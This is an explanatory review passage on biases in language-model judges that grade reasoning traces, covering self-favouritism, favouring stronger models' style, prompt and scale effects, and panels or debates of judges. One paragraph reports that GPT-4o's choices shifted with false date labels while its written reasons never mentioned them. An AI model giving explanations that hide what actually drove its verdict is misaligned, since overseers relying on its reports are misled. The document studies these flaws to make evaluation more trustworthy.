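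Even uniform leniency can change which trace ranks higher when step ratings are multiplied. Suppose one trace has three steps rated 0.80 and another has six rated 0.88. Their products are 0.51 and 0.46, so the shorter trace ranks higher. If a more lenient judge adds 0.08 to every rating, the products become 0.68 and 0.78, and the longer trace ranks higher. The longer trace has the higher mean and minimum in both cases.

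### Favouring one's own outputs

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to difficult questions against supplied reference answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash, also a Google model, was exceptionally lenient. Under every set of instructions, at least 96.6% of its mistakes were wrong answers it accepted. The researchers suggest it may favour answers from its own provider's models, but every answer came from one model, so it may be just as lenient with answers from other providers.

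To separate these explanations, at least two models have to judge each other's work as well as their own. Suppose they miss these shares of the flawed steps that experts have marked:

| Judge | Missed in model A's traces | Missed in model B's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 25% |
| Model B | 30% | 25% |

Model A is no more lenient than model B when judging B's traces, but when judging its own, it misses 10 percentage points more of the errors. This could be favouritism or a blind spot that affects both its solving and its judging. A model that wrongly treats 481 as prime may make that mistake as a solver and approve it as a judge, without favouring its own work. Using a judge from another model family helps in both cases, but less if it has the same blind spot.

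Judges can also respond to what they are told about an author. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled "new (2025)" and the second "old (1950)" than when the labels were reversed. Its written reasons never mentioned the date. The judges in this study are old and each test used only 100 pairs, but the result is a reason not to treat a judge's explanation as a record of what influenced it. Removing model names and dates from traces before rating them is an easy precaution.

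A judge may mark AI-written text more accurately than human text without favouring it. Mao and colleagues had the same judges mark AI-written solutions to the students' problems. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks out on 13% of these, compared with 29% of the students' answers. Rewriting the students' hardest-to-mark answers in a standard style barely helped, so untidy presentation wasn't the main cause. A judge that does well on AI traces may therefore do worse on human reasoning.

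### Favouring stronger models

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed judges two models' solutions to a mathematics problem and asked which were correct. When only one solution was correct, the judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% if the generally stronger model had written it, but was often below 20%, far worse than picking one at random, if the weaker model had.

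Simple features of the writing, such as patterns in the order of nouns and verbs, were enough to predict 70–75% of the verdicts. This fits the researchers' explanation that judges respond to a strong model's style, but doesn't prove it, because style is also correlated with correctness when stronger models write differently and are right more often.

The cases in which only the weaker model was right are also unusual. Many probably involve questions with a plausible wrong answer, and a judge similar to the stronger model may make the same mistake. The judges were open models from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But a judge that can't solve the problem can reasonably favor the more polished solution, even though doing so gives the wrong result in these cases.

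This bias can inflate the judge's result on the outcome test when researchers pool traces from several solvers. Suppose a strong solver gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weak one gets 40 of 100. A judge that rates traces only by which solver wrote them gives all the strong solver's traces 0.8 and all the weak solver's traces 0.5. Its pooled AUROC is 0.71, but its AUROC within each solver's traces is 0.50 because all the scores tie. Comparing only traces that share both the question and the solver removes this advantage.

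### Changing the prompt, the scale or the model

In the answer-checking test by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, detailed instructions hardly affected accuracy but changed the kind of mistake judges made. Acceptances of wrong answers made up 81.3% of mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt that included examples and a checking procedure. Lower reasoning effort made no clear difference.

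Average accuracy was 96.5%, which is probably too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, and the researchers used that verdict as the correct label. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would therefore have counted as correct.

Instructions to be lenient or strict affect some judges much more than others. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while Qwen3-14B's changed by only 0.1 points. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it rejected more correct answers.

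The rating scale can matter as much as the wording. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales, then converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing the scale alone shifted a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Most of the shift came from the scale from −3 to 3, probably because judges read 0 as "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". Without that scale, the average shift was 0.07 points. A scale from −1 to 1 could cause similar confusion for reasoning steps, since a "neutral" step might be doubtful, redundant or unhelpful.

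Newer versions of a judge aren't reliably better. Yang and colleagues compared four releases of MiniMax's model, from M2 to M2.7, on four datasets. None of the nine differences between consecutive releases on pairwise tasks was statistically significant, and the newest version still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. In the Qwen3 family, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on one difficult dataset from 46% to 62%, but further increases in size brought no reliable gains.

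A change in a solver's score may therefore come from a change in the judge. Researchers can check for this by keeping a fixed set of traces and rating them again whenever they change the judge's model, prompt or scale. If those ratings change, researchers need to rate the old solver's traces again before comparing it with the new one.

### Do panels of judges help?

*Reasoning Jury* is a system in which several judges first look for faulty steps independently. They then debate their findings under a moderator that can't see the trace, or a single model consolidates the findings. Wang and colleagues tested it on the expert-marked steps in *Hard2Verify*, so this evidence does concern steps. The table gives balanced F1 with debate:

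| Panel | Best member alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four others | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open-weight models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Three copies of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 72.5 |

Panels helped a lot unless one member was already much better than the rest. The members didn't have to be different models, because three runs of the same model also missed different errors. But part of the gain may come from making up for an overcautious prompt. The gpt-oss-120b panel's advantage over a single gpt-oss-120b falls from 13 points to about 8 when the single model gets simpler instructions.

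The way a panel combines its findings matters more than its size. Suppose each of three judges independently catches 40% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones:

| Rule | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 5% |
| At least two of three judges | 35% | 1% |
| Any of three judges | 78% | 14% |

Majority voting reduces false alarms, but it slightly increases missed errors, which are these judges' main problem. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, it scored roughly 9 to 26 points below debate. Keeping every flag from every judge captured most of debate's gain and beat debate in two of six panels. Debate's main practical benefit may be a shorter list of defects without duplicates or contradictions.

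The panel of three gpt-oss-120b copies cost $12.35 to check 200 solutions. One run of Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7. The panel used 7.6 times as many tokens and made about 11 times as many calls, so the saving comes entirely from the cheaper model. Replacing the debate with consolidation reduced the cost to $6.50 and the score to 80.3. The choice of moderator changed the open-weight panels' scores by about 3 to 4 points with debate and 6 with consolidation.

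Other studies found much smaller gains because their judges made the same mistakes. If the errors of K judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

effective number of judges = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Yang and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.7 between repeated runs of the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 between runs of the Qwen3 judges. Five runs with a correlation of 0.7 give about as much information as 1.3 independent runs, and five with a correlation of 0.95 give about as much as 1.04. Taking the majority vote of five runs raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

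Mixing models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be faulty human labels, since on most tasks the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. Still, using models with very different designs gave little protection against shared mistakes.

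These results are compatible with the gains from *Reasoning Jury* because the tasks differ. Yang and colleagues' judges chose between two answers, so another run usually repeated the first run's preference. The jury searched many steps for defects, and a run could miss a defect by not examining that step closely. If the copies' misses had been as strongly correlated as the Qwen3 judges' errors, keeping every flag in the 40% example would have raised the share of defects caught to only about 42%.

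Averaging also helps when judges are biased in different directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings of sentiment and toxicity by 35–37%, because some models rated too high and others too low. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Jev and all three language models rated lower than people did on six of the seven tasks with graded scales.

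Debate can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Laddha and colleagues had three copies of Qwen3-4B debate whether answers were correct. In 35–40% of cases where the copies initially disagreed, the others persuaded a correct copy to change its verdict, and overall accuracy fell from 87.8% to 87.0%. Majority voting among the best judges gained only 0.06 points, although faulty labels may also have limited what any panel could achieve.

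A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of judges, so experts should check some unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.
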